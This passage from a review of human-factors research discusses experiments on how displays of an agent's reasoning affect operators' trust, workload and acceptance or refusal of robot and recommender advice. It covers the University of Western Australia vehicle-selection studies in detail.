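A lasting drop in rated reliability after an error may be reasonable. Suppose an observer initially considers every level of reliability equally likely. If the robot handles *s* of *n* events correctly, the best estimate of its reliability is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After four events, the estimate is 67% for a robot that has made one mistake and 83% for one that has made none. After 12 more events without a mistake, the estimates are 89% and 94%. The gap narrows but does not close, much like the gap in participants' ratings. A transparent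 display would be harmful if it kept people from lowering their estimate after an error, but there is no sign of this in these results.

The study was one of the few in the squad-robot project to combine transparency with an unreliable agent. The Army Research Laboratory presented it as one of the few overall, but the agents in IMPACT and the convoy task were wrong in about a third of cases or more, and those experiments recorded how people responded to the errors.

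### A robot that asks questions

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues proposed that people should be able to reply to an agent. Lakhmani (2019), in *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming*, tested a version of this with 40 participants. A simulated robot searched a building while the participant watched the area outside, clicking a button to classify each person or vehicle that passed and to mark the dangerous ones. A second screen showed the robot's goal, reasons and predictions. In half the conditions, it also showed what the robot believed about the participant's goals and reasons, which Lyons called robot-of-human transparency.

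In half of the conditions, the robot also occasionally asked participants questions to confirm why they were acting in a certain way. Each participant worked under all four conditions. Participants found the robot more animate, likeable and intelligent when it asked questions, but they also missed more targets. Answering questions reduced the number of correct identifications only when the robot displayed nothing about its view of the participant.

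The misses are not surprising, because the questions appeared on one screen and the traffic on the other. Each question also temporarily replaced the messages from command and the robot's status, so participants lost some information while they answered. The display of the robot's beliefs about the participant may have made the questions quicker to answer, which would explain why they did less harm when it was present. Lakhmani had also predicted, on more general grounds, that questions would be a disadvantage without this display. As in the second IMPACT experiment, participants' preferences did not match what helped them.

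Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues used a similar task in 2022 to study how the robot should conduct such exchanges. When someone entered the area, the robot asked whether its description of the person was accurate. The 32 participants could confirm the description, or reject it and choose one of three corrections. The exchange ended there with a "directive" robot, while a "non-directive" robot then said whether it agreed with the answer. Each participant completed one session with light traffic, about one person or vehicle every ten seconds, and one with twice as much.

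The amount of traffic affected performance more than the robot's style did. Style made some difference to response times and workload, which the researchers thought might be due to the extra feedback from the non-directive robot. Because only one robot gave this feedback, it is hard to separate the effect of style from the effect of the added information.

Unlike the participants who only watched, these participants had to judge what the robot told them. They earned two points for confirming an accurate description. For an inaccurate one, they earned one point for rejecting it and another for picking the right correction. Both robots displayed their goals and reasons in the same way, so the results do not show whether transparency improved these judgements. An experimenter could use the same task to test this by varying the display and reporting correct confirmations and correct rejections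 separately.

Wright and colleagues also describe two findings that bear on two-way communication. In 2003, Fong and others let people question a robot they were guiding through a crowded area, but none did, saying they could tell the robot's state from its performance. Operators may therefore not ask for information that an interface would give them. In 2009, Rau and others found that Chinese participants accepted a robot's suggestions more often when it put them indirectly, while German participants accepted them less often. The wording of a suggestion can evidently change how often people accept it, even though the wording has no bearing on whether the suggestion is right.

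### Two people sharing nine robots

Real robots introduce noise and breakdowns that simulations tend to leave out. Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, had 18 students work in pairs to move six objects across a room with nine small robots. Each student held a tablet that overlaid graphics on the camera's view of the room, and dragged the graphics to command the robots. Each pair played four eight-minute games, with a different display in each:

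- no feedback from the robots
- labels and arrows on the robots themselves
- panels and a text log at the edges of the screen
- the labels and the panels together

The displays did not significantly affect how many points the pairs scored (p = .135), but they did affect participants' ratings. Participants rated their understanding of their partner's intentions highest with the combined display, and their understanding of the robots highest with the labels alone. Overall trust was highest with the panels. Reported effort was highest with no feedback and lowest with the combined display.

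Patel and colleagues converted the rankings on the various measures into points and named the combined display the overall winner, with 43.5 points against 40 for the labels, 39 for the panels and 17.5 for no feedback. The gap between some feedback and none is much more convincing than the differences among the three informative displays. Even so, that gap is based mostly on opinions, and the two members of a pair played the same games, so their ratings were not independent. The pairs also improved with practice over the four games, which may have hidden a real effect of the displays on their scores.

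The researchers matched their features to the levels of the SAT model but did not test the levels. The labels and the panels each covered all three levels, so the experiment compared where information appeared on the screen. The matching was also loose. The researchers assigned the text log to Level 3, which concerns projection, but the log listed the last three commands that the other operator had given.

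### Taking over from an autonomous robot

In Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues' *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025), a wheeled robot followed a set route through a simulated disaster site, and the operator could take over and drive it at any time. The operator had five minutes to find victims and bring the robot to the end point, while also deciding whether pairs of three-dimensional shapes were identical or mirror images.

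Each participant did this once with an ordinary display of the map, camera feed and radiation readings, and once with three extra scores that summarised the situation. The scores ran from 0 to 1 and covered signs of human activity (such as personal belongings), the radiation level, and noise in the laser sensor that the robot used to navigate. The first two describe the environment, while the noise score comes close to what the SAT model calls the agent's limitations, since heavy noise could disable autonomous navigation.

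The researchers analysed data from 14 people. With the scores on display, participants reported lower workload (p = .007), were quicker to switch between autonomous and manual driving when the situation changed (p = .040), and trusted their own awareness more (p = .031). Displaying the scores did not significantly improve the number of victims they found (p = .102), their performance on the shapes or how often they reached the end point.

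The fall in workload fits the prediction that a display can save effort by providing inferences operators would otherwise have to make themselves. Operators no longer had to work out from a camera image whether scattered objects meant that someone was nearby. But Ruan and colleagues tested 12 measures without correcting for the number of tests, on the grounds that the study was exploratory. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about .004, and none of the results has one that low.

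People may have switched faster because of the warning sound that played whenever a score rose, rather than because of the summary. A control condition with the sound but no scores would separate the two effects. Some participants waited for the three-second sound to finish before they switched, so a shorter sound might have made them even faster.

Participants who had little trust in the system mostly drove the robot themselves when they had the scores, and mostly left it in autonomous mode when they didn't. Ruan and colleagues suggest that people who distrust a robot will take control only if they feel they understand its surroundings. If so, low trust does not always lead to disuse, and an operator may leave a distrusted robot in autonomous mode because they see no better option. With 14 participants, this is no more than a hypothesis.

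The experiment also did not establish whether people took over at the right moments. The researchers had advised them to switch to manual driving when the situation changed, so a quick switch partly reflects that advice. Because the researchers knew in advance where the laser noise would occur, they could have scored each takeover as necessary or unnecessary, the equivalent of hits and false alarms for a robot that operates without requesting permission.

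## Repeated-trial experiments on selecting an uncrewed vehicle

People who watch or drive a robot seldom make decisions that an experimenter can score as right or wrong. Researchers at the University of Western Australia have returned to tasks that do involve such decisions. Their participants accept or refuse advice about uncrewed vehicles, as in IMPACT, but most of the experiments give each person between 120 and 200 missions. More detailed displays have generally helped participants accept correct advice, often faster, but have helped them much less to refuse wrong advice.

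### The vehicle-selection task

The researchers designed the displays in consultation with Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, a government research body. Each mission shows a map with a search area and two vehicles, which may travel by air, land or water. The participant compares the vehicles on three capabilities: time to reach the area, how easily others could discover them, and fuel use. Lower scores are better on all three.

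Each capability has a weighting, and the better vehicle is the one that performs better on the capabilities with the larger combined weighting. If the weightings are 80%, 10% and 10%, the participant only needs to compare the vehicles on the first capability, but if they are 45%, 45% and 10%, the participant has to compare them on at least two.

Four environmental factors, such as rain or traffic, also appear on the map as symbols. Each symbol has a label beside it showing which capability the factor affects and by how much. A factor affects a vehicle only if its symbol lies on that vehicle's route.

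The agent in this task is software called the Recommender. It proposes one vehicle as Plan A and offers the other as Plan B. The participant chooses between them within a time limit, and afterwards the screen shows whether the Recommender and the participant were right.

The Recommender can make mistakes by overlooking a relevant factor or miscalculating its effect. In IMPACT, by contrast, the agent reasoned from accurate premises but lacked information that only the operator had. Here the participant has no private information, and the Recommender's mistakes involve facts that are on the screen. Its explanation contains the same mistake as its advice.

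### One mission on three displays

In a hypothetical mission, the choice is between an aircraft and a boat. A storm on the aircraft's route adds 10 minutes to its journey, and a current on the boat's route reduces its fuel use by 3. The other two factors lie off both routes, so they do not matter.

| Capability | Weighting | Aircraft | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to destination | 45% | 18, or 28 with the storm | 24 |
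| Discoverability | 45% | 42 | 36 |
| Fuel consumption | 10% | 25 | 31, or 28 with the current |

The boat is the right choice because it wins on time and discoverability, which together carry 90% of the weight. But if the Recommender doesn't account for the storm, it compares 18 minutes with 24 and recommends the aircraft, which then wins on time as well as fuel, for a combined weight of 55%.

The low display shows only how the Recommender treated the weightings, using taller table rows for time and discoverability than for fuel. This information is accurate but doesn't reveal the error. The participant has to find the storm on the map, add 10 to 18 and redo the comparison.

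Some experiments include a medium display, which adds a bar graph of the Recommender's final scores. The aircraft's time bar shows 18. A participant who has worked out that it should show 28 can tell from the bar that the Recommender is wrong, but not why.

The high display adds the steps behind each score. The symbol for the current and the figure −3 appear above the boat's fuel bar. Nothing appears above the aircraft's time bar, although the map shows a storm on its route. The participant can catch this omission by comparing the symbols with the map, without doing any arithmetic. If the Recommender had counted the storm but added only 4 minutes, the storm symbol would appear and the participant would have to check the number beside it.

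In most versions, the high display also puts a green border around the better bar for each capability and labels the vehicles "better" and "poorer". In this mission, the aircraft would wrongly get the green border for time. A hurried participant who looked only at the borders would see that the aircraft had two of the three and accept the advice. The display therefore lets participants check the Recommender quickly, but agreeing with it based on the borders alone is even quicker.

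Some errors leave the recommendation correct. If the Recommender had accounted for the storm but not the current, it would have overstated the boat's fuel use and still recommended the boat. The researchers include missions like this so that participants cannot succeed just by choosing Plan B whenever they notice a mistake.

The researchers roughly equate the high display with all three levels of the SAT model. But showing how a score was produced is at least as much reasoning (Level 2) as projection (Level 3), and the high display usually adds both at once. The experiments are therefore better evidence about showing how an agent reached its result than about either level alone.

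### Why the number of missions matters

Mercado and colleagues gave each IMPACT participant eight missions with each display. The advice was right in five and wrong in three, which is too few missions to estimate each person's sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c). In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave each participant 100 missions with each of two displays, and the Recommender was wrong in 25 of each 100.

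Over eight missions, a participant who tends to accept 86% of right advice and refuse 72% of wrong advice has about a two-in-three chance of getting everything right or everything wrong on at least one of the two kinds of advice. To keep d′ finite when this happens, Tatasciore and her co-authors used a common adjustment that replaces rates of 0 with 0.5/*n* and rates of 1 with (*n* − 0.5)/*n*, where *n* is the number of recommendations of that kind. With this adjustment, a participant who makes no mistakes gets a d′ of 2.25 over eight missions but 4.53 over 100, a difference that comes entirely from the number of missions.

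Chance also affects the estimates less over a long session. For the same participant, the standard error of d′ is about 0.32 over 100 missions. Over eight missions, the same approximate formula gives about 1.0, roughly three times the difference between displays that the 2024 experiment found. The standard error of c is half that of d′ in each case.

With long sessions, the researchers can calculate both measures for every participant and test the differences directly.

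### Two discouraging early results

The series began in 2021 with *Effect of automation transparency in the management of multiple unmanned vehicles*, by Bhaskara and others. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, when the automation was more transparent, participants in that study were more inclined to agree with it, rejected less of its wrong advice and were worse overall at telling right advice from wrong. This loss of sensitivity is more serious than the bias toward agreeing, because participants could not have made up for it by agreeing more or less readily.

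In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) examined whether people use advice differently when mistakes cost more. They used payments to make some missions riskier than others. Participants could check the advice with a calculator, but each check cost them money.

When the risk was high, participants checked more often, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported higher workload. The fuller display reduced calculator use and removed the extra time participants otherwise spent on high-risk decisions. It did not make decisions more accurate or change workload.

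Loft and colleagues count the reduction in checking as a benefit, and it may be one. A display that shows the agent's calculations makes some of the operator's own unnecessary, and participants kept their money. But people might also check less because a detailed display looks convincing. Checking less is harmless only if reading the agent's working can replace an independent calculation, and when the agent has miscalculated, the operator needs to check that working.

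The effect of risk may not be reliable either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) varied payments in the same way and found no effect of risk on accuracy. Operators in that experiment sometimes chose their own display.

### More and less reliable advice

Most of the later results are better. In the reliability experiment, whose main finding was mentioned earlier with IMPACT, Gegoff and colleagues divided 193 people into four groups. Each group completed 120 missions with either the medium or the high display and a Recommender that was reliable in either 65% or 90% of missions. A mission counted as reliable only if both the recommendation and the information behind it were correct. The Recommender therefore named the right vehicle somewhat more often than these percentages suggest, because some missions counted as unreliable only for errors in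 the information.

Participants also had to say in every mission whether the Recommender's information was accurate. A hit required both accepting the right vehicle and judging the information correctly. The hit rate was 94% with the high display and 88% with the medium one. It was clearly lower for the less reliable Recommender with the medium display, but reliability made no significant difference with the high display.

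Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the high display prevented disuse. This is a little uncertain because, under the strict standard, participants who accepted the right vehicle but overlooked a harmless error did not score a hit, even though that is not disuse in the ordinary sense. The results were the same for the 90 missions that were identical at both levels of reliability, so differences in mission difficulty do not explain them.

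The results for wrong advice are harder to interpret. With the high display, participants refused 76% of wrong recommendations from the less reliable Recommender but only 65% from the more reliable one. With the medium display, reliability had no significant effect, and participants refused 67% of wrong recommendations from the more reliable Recommender. When the advice was usually right, the high display did not lead to noticeably more misuse than the medium display, but any advantage it had in catching errors seems to have disappeared.

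Even this finding is tentative, because the direct test of whether the display changed the effect of reliability on refusals was not significant (p = .12), and the p-value of .02 for the comparison between 76% and 65% comes from a one-tailed test. The more reliable Recommender also gave wrong advice in at most 12 of the 120 missions, so a single decision changed a participant's refusal rate by at least eight percentage points.

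If the drop is real, it is probably because people study an explanation less closely when its source is nearly always right. Participants did decide faster with the more reliable Recommender, taking 14.3 seconds to make a correct decision, compared with 17.2 with the less reliable one. The high display also cut decision time, from 18.0 seconds with the medium display to 13.5, and reduced NASA-TLX workload from 57.6 to 53.0. The researchers had no record of where participants looked, so they could not tell whether people ignored the extra information or read it without understanding it.

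Participants rated their trust in the more reliable Recommender at 3.14 on a five-point scale and in the less reliable one at 2.30. The transparency of the display had no significant effect on trust. Trust that varies with reliability is better evidence of calibration than a simple rise in trust, but here it shows only that participants noticed the overall error rate, which they could learn from the feedback after each mission.

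### Less time and a second task

Bhaskara had asked whether time pressure or additional work would undermine the benefits of transparency. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds per mission. With 12 seconds, participants used the advice less accurately, caught fewer of the Recommender's errors and reported higher workload. The high-transparency display improved accuracy, trust and usability overall but did not reduce the harm from time pressure.

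The shorter limit of 12 seconds would cut short many otherwise correct decisions. In the 2024 experiment, which allowed 25 seconds, participants took between 10 and 12 seconds on average to reach a correct decision. A display that is quicker to read could help most under such time pressure, but matching symbols between a map and a graph also takes time, and checking is the easiest step to skip.

In *Do concurrent task demands impact the benefit of automation transparency?* (2023), Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft gave participants a second task to do at the same time. The results were similar in that participants were better at telling right advice from wrong with the high display, but the display did not offset the negative effects of the second task. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in both experiments the improvement came more from accepting right advice than from refusing wrong advice,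 and that participants became more inclined to agree with the advice.

These findings answer Bhaskara's question fairly clearly. A fuller display still helps operators under pressure, but designers can't rely on explanations to make busy operators as accurate as they would be with time to spare.

### Right advice, wrong advice and stated confidence

The 2024 experiment shows in the most detail what the high display changes. Each of the 131 students used both displays with a Recommender that was right in 75% of missions.

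| Average result | Low display | High display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice refused | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1–10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

All these differences were significant except the one for wrong advice. With the high display, agreement with right advice rose from 86% to 91%, while refusals of wrong advice barely changed, from 72% to 73%. If participants had only become more willing to agree, without judging the vehicles any better, refusals would have fallen to about 63%. Participants also discriminated better, which roughly cancelled out the effect of their greater willingness to agree on refusals.

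The extra agreement was not necessarily a mistake. If the Recommender is right three times in four, participants would make the most correct decisions with a c of about −0.61 at the sensitivity they showed with the low display, and about −0.51 at the sensitivity they showed with the high display. They were more sceptical than this with both displays, but the high display brought them closer to the best value. This calculation gives equal weight to both kinds of error.

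The experiment mainly tested whether the Recommender should also state its confidence. About half the participants saw the Recommender labeled "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned in training that these meant 90% and 60%. The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, time, workload or trust, and did not make the high display more useful.

Participants paid attention to the labels, which changed how readily they agreed with the Recommender. When it was only somewhat confident, they refused 74% of its wrong advice, compared with 64% when it was highly confident, but they also accepted less of its right advice (87% compared with 91%). Their ability to tell right advice from wrong (sensitivity) did not differ significantly between the two confidence levels.

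At a d′ of about 1.9, adjusting the threshold perfectly to each of the two labels would raise accuracy by less than two percentage points over keeping the best single threshold throughout.

Operators can use an overall confidence level to judge how carefully to check the advice, but not to see where the problem might be. That may be why the IMPACT displays, which showed specific uncertainties, seem to have worked better.

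### Information with and without a recommendation

In all these experiments, the explanation came with the Recommender's advice. People might have used the explanation to judge that advice, or to work out the answer themselves with little attention to it. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) separated these two uses by showing the same information with and without a recommendation.

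Gegoff and colleagues had reason to think that the recommendation might do harm, because some researchers argue that people who receive an answer have less reason to study the information behind it. Without a recommendation, the information is more useful to them, so they should read it more carefully. The team therefore predicted that extra information might help most when there was no recommendation.

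The experiment had 142 students in three groups. One group saw only the basic screen, one had the medium display and one had the high display. Everyone completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without, in an order that varied between participants. The Recommender named the right vehicle in 82.5% of missions. In both blocks, participants with the medium or high display also had to say after each choice whether the information had been accurate.

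Participants chose the right vehicle in 89% of missions with recommendations and 85% without, and made correct decisions about a second faster with them. The recommendations improved their results even though participants working alone were slightly more accurate than the Recommender. This can happen when participants and the Recommender make different mistakes and participants can sometimes tell which of them is wrong.

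The comparison also provides the baseline that Skraaning and colleagues had called for and IMPACT lacked. People did better with the advice than without it, at least in the vehicle-selection task.

Contrary to the prediction, the additional information significantly improved decisions only when participants also had recommendations. With recommendations, participants who used the medium or high display chose correctly in 91% of missions, significantly more than those who used the basic screen (p = .01, a difference of half a standard deviation). Without recommendations, participants with the additional information chose correctly in 86% of missions, which was not significantly better than with the basic screen.

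That conclusion should be treated with caution because it comes from comparing a significant result with a nonsignificant one. The direct test of whether the benefit of information depended on the recommendation found no reliable difference (p = .28), and the overall effect of information on accuracy was not significant either (p = .11). The researchers had planned the separate comparisons in advance, mainly to see whether they could replicate their earlier findings. The experiment does not support the idea that designers should show the information and leave out the advice, but it also does not establish that the information is useless without advice.

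If the pattern is real, it may be because a recommendation gives people something to test. A participant who has chosen the boat and then sees the Recommender recommend the aircraft knows that one of the two choices is wrong, and can use the graph to find the mistake. Without a recommendation, nothing prompts the participant to check the choice again. The experiment did not test this explanation.

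### Did people read more carefully without advice?

Participants correctly judged the accuracy of the information in 94% of missions without recommendations and 93% with them, a significant difference (p = .04). Gegoff and colleagues take this as a sign that people examine information more closely when they are not given a recommendation. They also note that extra information significantly increased workload only when there was no recommendation.

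However, the difference is only one percentage point, or less than one mission in a block of 60. The higher workload is also ambiguous. People may report more effort because they are reading more carefully or because they have more to do themselves.

The experiment may have hidden a larger effect, because participants had to say after every mission whether the information was accurate and then learned the right answer, which gave them a strong reason to check it. An operator who receives recommendations all day without being asked about their accuracy might check far less. The high scores in both blocks show that participants could detect errors when the task required it, but not that they would have looked for errors otherwise.

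### Faster with more to read

The medium and high displays differed more in the effort they required than in accuracy. The table gives averages over both blocks. The researchers left the basic screen out of the trust and usability comparisons because it made no recommendations, so participants had no system to rate.

| Average result | Basic screen | Medium display | High display |
|---|---|---|---|
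| Time for a correct decision | 14.2 s | 19.9 s | 15.7 s |
| NASA-TLX workload (0–100) | 51.3 | 59.3 | 52.9 |
| Trust (1–5) | – | 2.14 | 2.57 |
| Usability (0–100) | – | 57.4 | 62.6 |

Participants with the medium display took over four seconds longer than those with the high display, although their screens showed less. A partial explanation can take more effort than either a complete one or none. The invented mission suggests that this is because the medium display gives final scores without the steps, so people have to recalculate a score to check it. With the high display, they can check the steps one at a time.

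This result goes against the prediction that workload rises with the amount of information. It also differs from the second IMPACT experiment, where people took longer with the fullest display. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the result to their simple graphical symbols, noting that other researchers have used text or more complicated graphics. But neither the medium nor the high display was faster than the basic screen, so transparency saved time only in the comparison of the high display with the medium one.

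The fuller displays did not significantly improve participants' judgement of whether the information was accurate, even though the high display was designed to expose errors. It seems instead to have let them reach the same judgement sooner. With recommendations, either kind of extra information increased sensitivity from about 2.0 with the basic screen to as much as 2.5, and again made participants more inclined to agree.

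Average trust was below the midpoint of the scale with both displays, even though the system was right more than four times in five and participants followed most of its advice.

### Telling people that their trust is inappropriate

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) used the vehicle-selection task to test feedback for people who agree with a system's advice too readily or not readily enough. Each participant used a low-transparency and a high-transparency display. Half of the conditions added trust-calibration feedback, a message telling participants to take their time and check the display carefully when their trust was inappropriate.

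The high display again improved how accurately people used the advice, as well as decision time, workload, trust and usability. The feedback neither improved accuracy nor increased the benefit of the high display. The researchers had hoped the feedback message would prompt people to check and the display would give them something to check.

Lee and See's distinction between calibration and resolution in trust helps to explain the failure. A message about inappropriate trust concerns how a person has been treating the advice in general, but to improve d′, the person has to know which recommendation is wrong. Someone who has just accepted a bad plan may respond to the message by becoming warier, but will then refuse more good plans along with the bad ones. The missing storm symbol, in contrast, is evidence about one recommendation.

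The instruction to check carefully could have helped if participants had been neglecting the display, but perhaps most of them were already checking as well as they could. Telling people to be careful also does not teach them what to compare. In the related experiments, participants used less than half of the 25 seconds available, which suggests that they felt they had seen enough.

The message may also have told participants little that they did not already know. In the group's other experiments, participants learn after every mission whether they and the Recommender were right. With that feedback, a further warning would largely repeat bad news. Such a warning might be more useful to an operator who seldom learns how decisions turned out. But then the system would seldom have that information either, and it can't detect that someone has trusted it too much without information showing that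 its advice was wrong.

The result does not rule out a small benefit from feedback, because the feedback comparison was between different people and was therefore less precise than the display comparison, in which every participant used both displays. Another kind of message might also work better. The 2021 study of decision risk found that people rejected more wrong advice when errors cost them money, so how carefully they check can change. Researchers could test whether people lack the motivation to check or don't know how by giving them a message that points to a neglected part of the display, such as "compare the symbols on the route with those above the bars".

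### Novices and practice

The participants were mostly students aged about 20 who had never managed uncrewed vehicles. Training usually lasted 30 to 45 minutes, including 20 practice missions without the Recommender. Participants were still improving when the sessions ended.

Practice may matter particularly for the high-transparency display. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, people used different displays in three blocks of 50 missions. Sensitivity did not differ between the low- and high-transparency displays in the first block, but it was higher with the high-transparency display in the last (p = .03). People may need time to learn which parts of a graph are worth reading, so a short experiment could underestimate the benefits of the high-transparency display.

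*The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) compared no, medium and high transparency on the same kind of task. More transparency improved accuracy for people with better attention control but did not help those with poorer control. An average improvement can therefore hide a group that gains nothing, and armed forces that select operators partly for their attention might see larger benefits than university experiments do. Gegoff and colleagues used the same three levels of transparency in their 2025 experiment and measured attention control but did not report it, so the two papers may describe some of the same people.

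### One decision at a time

Except in the study of concurrent tasks, participants made one decision at a time, as in IMPACT, and never had to repair a plan or notice for themselves that a decision was due. The mission descriptions also had no bearing on the choice, so participants could ignore each mission's purpose, which a real operator could not do.

The long series of similar missions makes d′ and c measurable, but it is also artificial. Participants received a wrong recommendation every few missions and learned immediately whether they had caught it, so they could learn the Recommender's two kinds of mistake and look for them. An operator in the field might work for weeks without seeing an error, and the first might be a kind that training had not covered. Gegoff and colleagues recommend repeating the experiments without immediate feedback, since operators in the field may not receive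 any.

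## Displays and models that adjust how much is shown

In most of the vehicle-selection experiments, the researchers decided how much information about the agent each participant saw. But a fuller display may be worth reading only on hard missions. Designers could instead let operators ask for more information or have software estimate how much they need. So far, neither approach has clearly led to better decisions than a good fixed display.

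### Letting the operator ask

Tatasciore and colleagues tested the first approach in 2025, using the vehicle-selection task and a Recommender that was right in 80% of missions. They expected people who asked for the fuller display to read it more thoroughly, since asking suggests they value the information. Careful reading might then help participants reject more wrong advice, which the group's earlier displays had mostly failed to do.

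In the first experiment, 73 students completed 150 missions each. Every mission began with a six-second preview of the weightings, the environmental factors and the stakes, but not the vehicles' scores or the advice. Participants rated the mission's difficulty from 1 to 10. In 50 of the missions, they then chose between the low and high displays. In the other 100, the researchers assigned the displays in a random order.

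Participants chose the high display on 39% of missions. They had rated the difficulty of these missions at 5.5 on average, compared with 3.9 for the missions where they kept the low display. Risk did not significantly affect their choice, although mistakes on high-risk missions cost them more of their bonus. Twelve people never asked for the high display and four always did.

Participants were no more accurate when they could choose what to look at than they were with either fixed display. They also reported a higher workload after the block with choices, though it was half as long as the other. The researchers suggest that choosing itself took some effort.

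### More agreement with the same sensitivity

The two fixed displays differed mainly in how readily participants agreed with the Recommender. The first two results columns give the researchers' averages, and the third gives a rough estimate calculated from those averages with the usual signal-detection formulas.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Response bias (c) | Wrong advice refused (estimate) |
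|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed low | 88% | −0.30 | 72% |
| Participant's choice | 91% | −0.42 | 69% |
| Fixed high | 92% | −0.48 | 67% |

Participants accepted significantly more right advice with the fixed high display than with the fixed low one. They were also significantly more inclined to agree with advice whether it was right or wrong, and their sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell right advice from wrong, did not differ significantly. On average, they refused less wrong advice with the high display, as their greater inclination to agree would suggest, but this difference was not significant (p = .09).

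The extra agreement did little harm here. Over 50 missions, ten of them with wrong advice, a participant with the high display would accept about 1.6 more right recommendations and 0.5 more wrong ones. That is a net gain of about one correct decision, which is worthwhile as long as accepting wrong advice does no more than about three times the harm of refusing right advice. Participants would have made the most correct decisions with a c of about −0.77, so they could have agreed even more readily. However, telling them that the Recommender is right four times in five might have increased agreement as much as the bar graph did.

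The high display improved sensitivity in earlier experiments with nearly the same displays, but not in this one. Tatasciore and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The preview may have given participants some of the benefit in advance, and the random switching between displays may have kept them from developing a routine for reading the fuller one.

### The second experiment

The researchers therefore removed the preview and the stakes, and gave 88 new students a separate block of 50 missions with each display. In the block with a choice, the low display appeared first and participants could click at any time to see the rest of the information. They clicked on 43% of missions, though 21 people never did and 12 always did.

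Participants accepted more correct advice with the fixed high display, or when they could choose the display, than with the fixed low display. Refusals of wrong advice again did not differ significantly. The overall test for sensitivity was not significant (p = .07), although sensitivity was higher with the fixed high display by the last block, and an estimate pooling six of the group's experiments also showed an advantage for that display. Having a choice did not improve accuracy over either fixed display.

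Participants made correct decisions faster with the fixed high display than with the fixed low one, but having a choice of display did not make them significantly faster. They trusted the Recommender more when they had a choice than when they had only the low display (p = .03). Trust also rose without any clear improvement in judgement in several earlier experiments.

### Difficulty and the need to check

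Choosing how much to see did not help, perhaps partly because the advice on a hard mission, such as one with equal weightings, is not necessarily wrong. In the first experiment, participants chose a display before they saw the recommendation, so they could not respond to any sign that it was wrong. In the second they could, but 63% of those who ever asked for more information said they decided based on the mission's difficulty.

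The first experiment weakly suggests that participants chose sensibly when to use the high display. They used it 39% of the time, which should have produced about 39% of its effect if they had picked missions at random. Instead, they got about three-quarters of its effect on acceptance of right advice and two-thirds of its effect on bias. These fractions come from small, rounded differences, so chance could easily explain them.

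The researchers could not tell whether the high-transparency display helped on the missions where participants asked for it, because those missions were probably harder than the others. An experimenter could find out by granting a random half of the requests and comparing decisions made with and without the display.

Asking for more information was also unusually easy. The researchers made the high display appear at once and kept it from cluttering the screen, because participants in a pilot study had been more reluctant to select it than expected. Operators would probably ask less often if their displays loaded slowly or covered part of a map.

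### Asking for information or stepping through it

Displays on demand had more encouraging results in another experiment. *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020) compared people who could request parts of an agent's explanation with people who had to step through all of it in a fixed order. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, people in the on-request group asked for more information on 68% of trials. They also decided faster and trusted the agent more, and the two groups were similarly accurate.

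*Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (Madumal, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a workshop collection, includes an early report from Vered's team on a study of 36 students. The students used various uncrewed vehicles to watch over sites on land and at sea. The agent proposed two plans, and the students chose the better one or said that neither was suitable. Tabs on the screen held the facts as the agent perceived them, the inferences it drew from them, and its predictions with their uncertainties.

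| Average result | On demand | Fixed order | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 55.0% | 50.6% | .31 |
| Response time (units unclear) | 55.5 | 65.0 | .04 |
| Trust | 4.04 | 3.66 | .01 |
| Usability | 2.23 | 2.13 | .25 |

Participants with information on demand responded about 15% faster. The difference in performance was not significant, so the results don't show that choosing when to request information improved their decisions.

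The two teams also compared choice with different alternatives, and being able to choose is worth more when the alternative is slow. In Vered's experiment, the alternative was having to go through the whole explanation, so people with a choice could save time just by skipping parts they did not need. In the Australian experiments, the fixed high display showed everything at once, and participants could already ignore whatever they liked.

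The difference between 68% and about 41% may have a similar cause. Vered's team made their task complex enough that participants would need to rely on the agent's advice, and participants who didn't open a tab saw the plans with no explanation. Participants in the vehicle-selection task could work out the answer from the map and the weightings, without the high display.

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) recommend showing information to US Army aviators selectively or on demand. Their experiment compared displays that always explained the automation with displays that did not, so it did not test this recommendation directly.

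### A robot that selects its own display

Operators may not know when they need to check, and deciding takes some of their attention. In the second approach, software decides for them. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) describes a method, developed for a simulated reconnaissance robot, that estimates the operator's trust and workload and selects a display based on those estimates.

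Participants searched 15 buildings per mission as fast as they could. Before each search, the robot reported whether it had detected gunmen and recommended light or heavy armour. A search took three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy armour, but participants in light armour who met gunmen lost another 20 seconds. Half the buildings contained gunmen, and the robot was right 70% of the time.

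The low display gave only the report and the recommendation. The medium display added a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensors indicated. The high display also included seven thermal images from inside the building, which participants could inspect for themselves.

To describe how people respond, Akash and colleagues used a partially observable Markov decision process. This is a standard method for choosing actions when the state that matters is hidden and has to be inferred from what can be observed. The model has three parts:

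- The hidden states are trust and workload, each of which is either low or high.
- The observations are whether the participant agrees with the recommendation and how long the response takes.
- The inputs are the robot's current recommendation, whether its previous one was right, and the display level. The software controls only the display level.

The researchers estimated the probabilities using data from 196 people recruited online, each of whom used all three displays. In the fitted model, people with high trust agree with the robot 98% of the time, and people with low trust disagree more than 99% of the time. Response times average about 0.7 seconds under low workload and 3 seconds under high workload.
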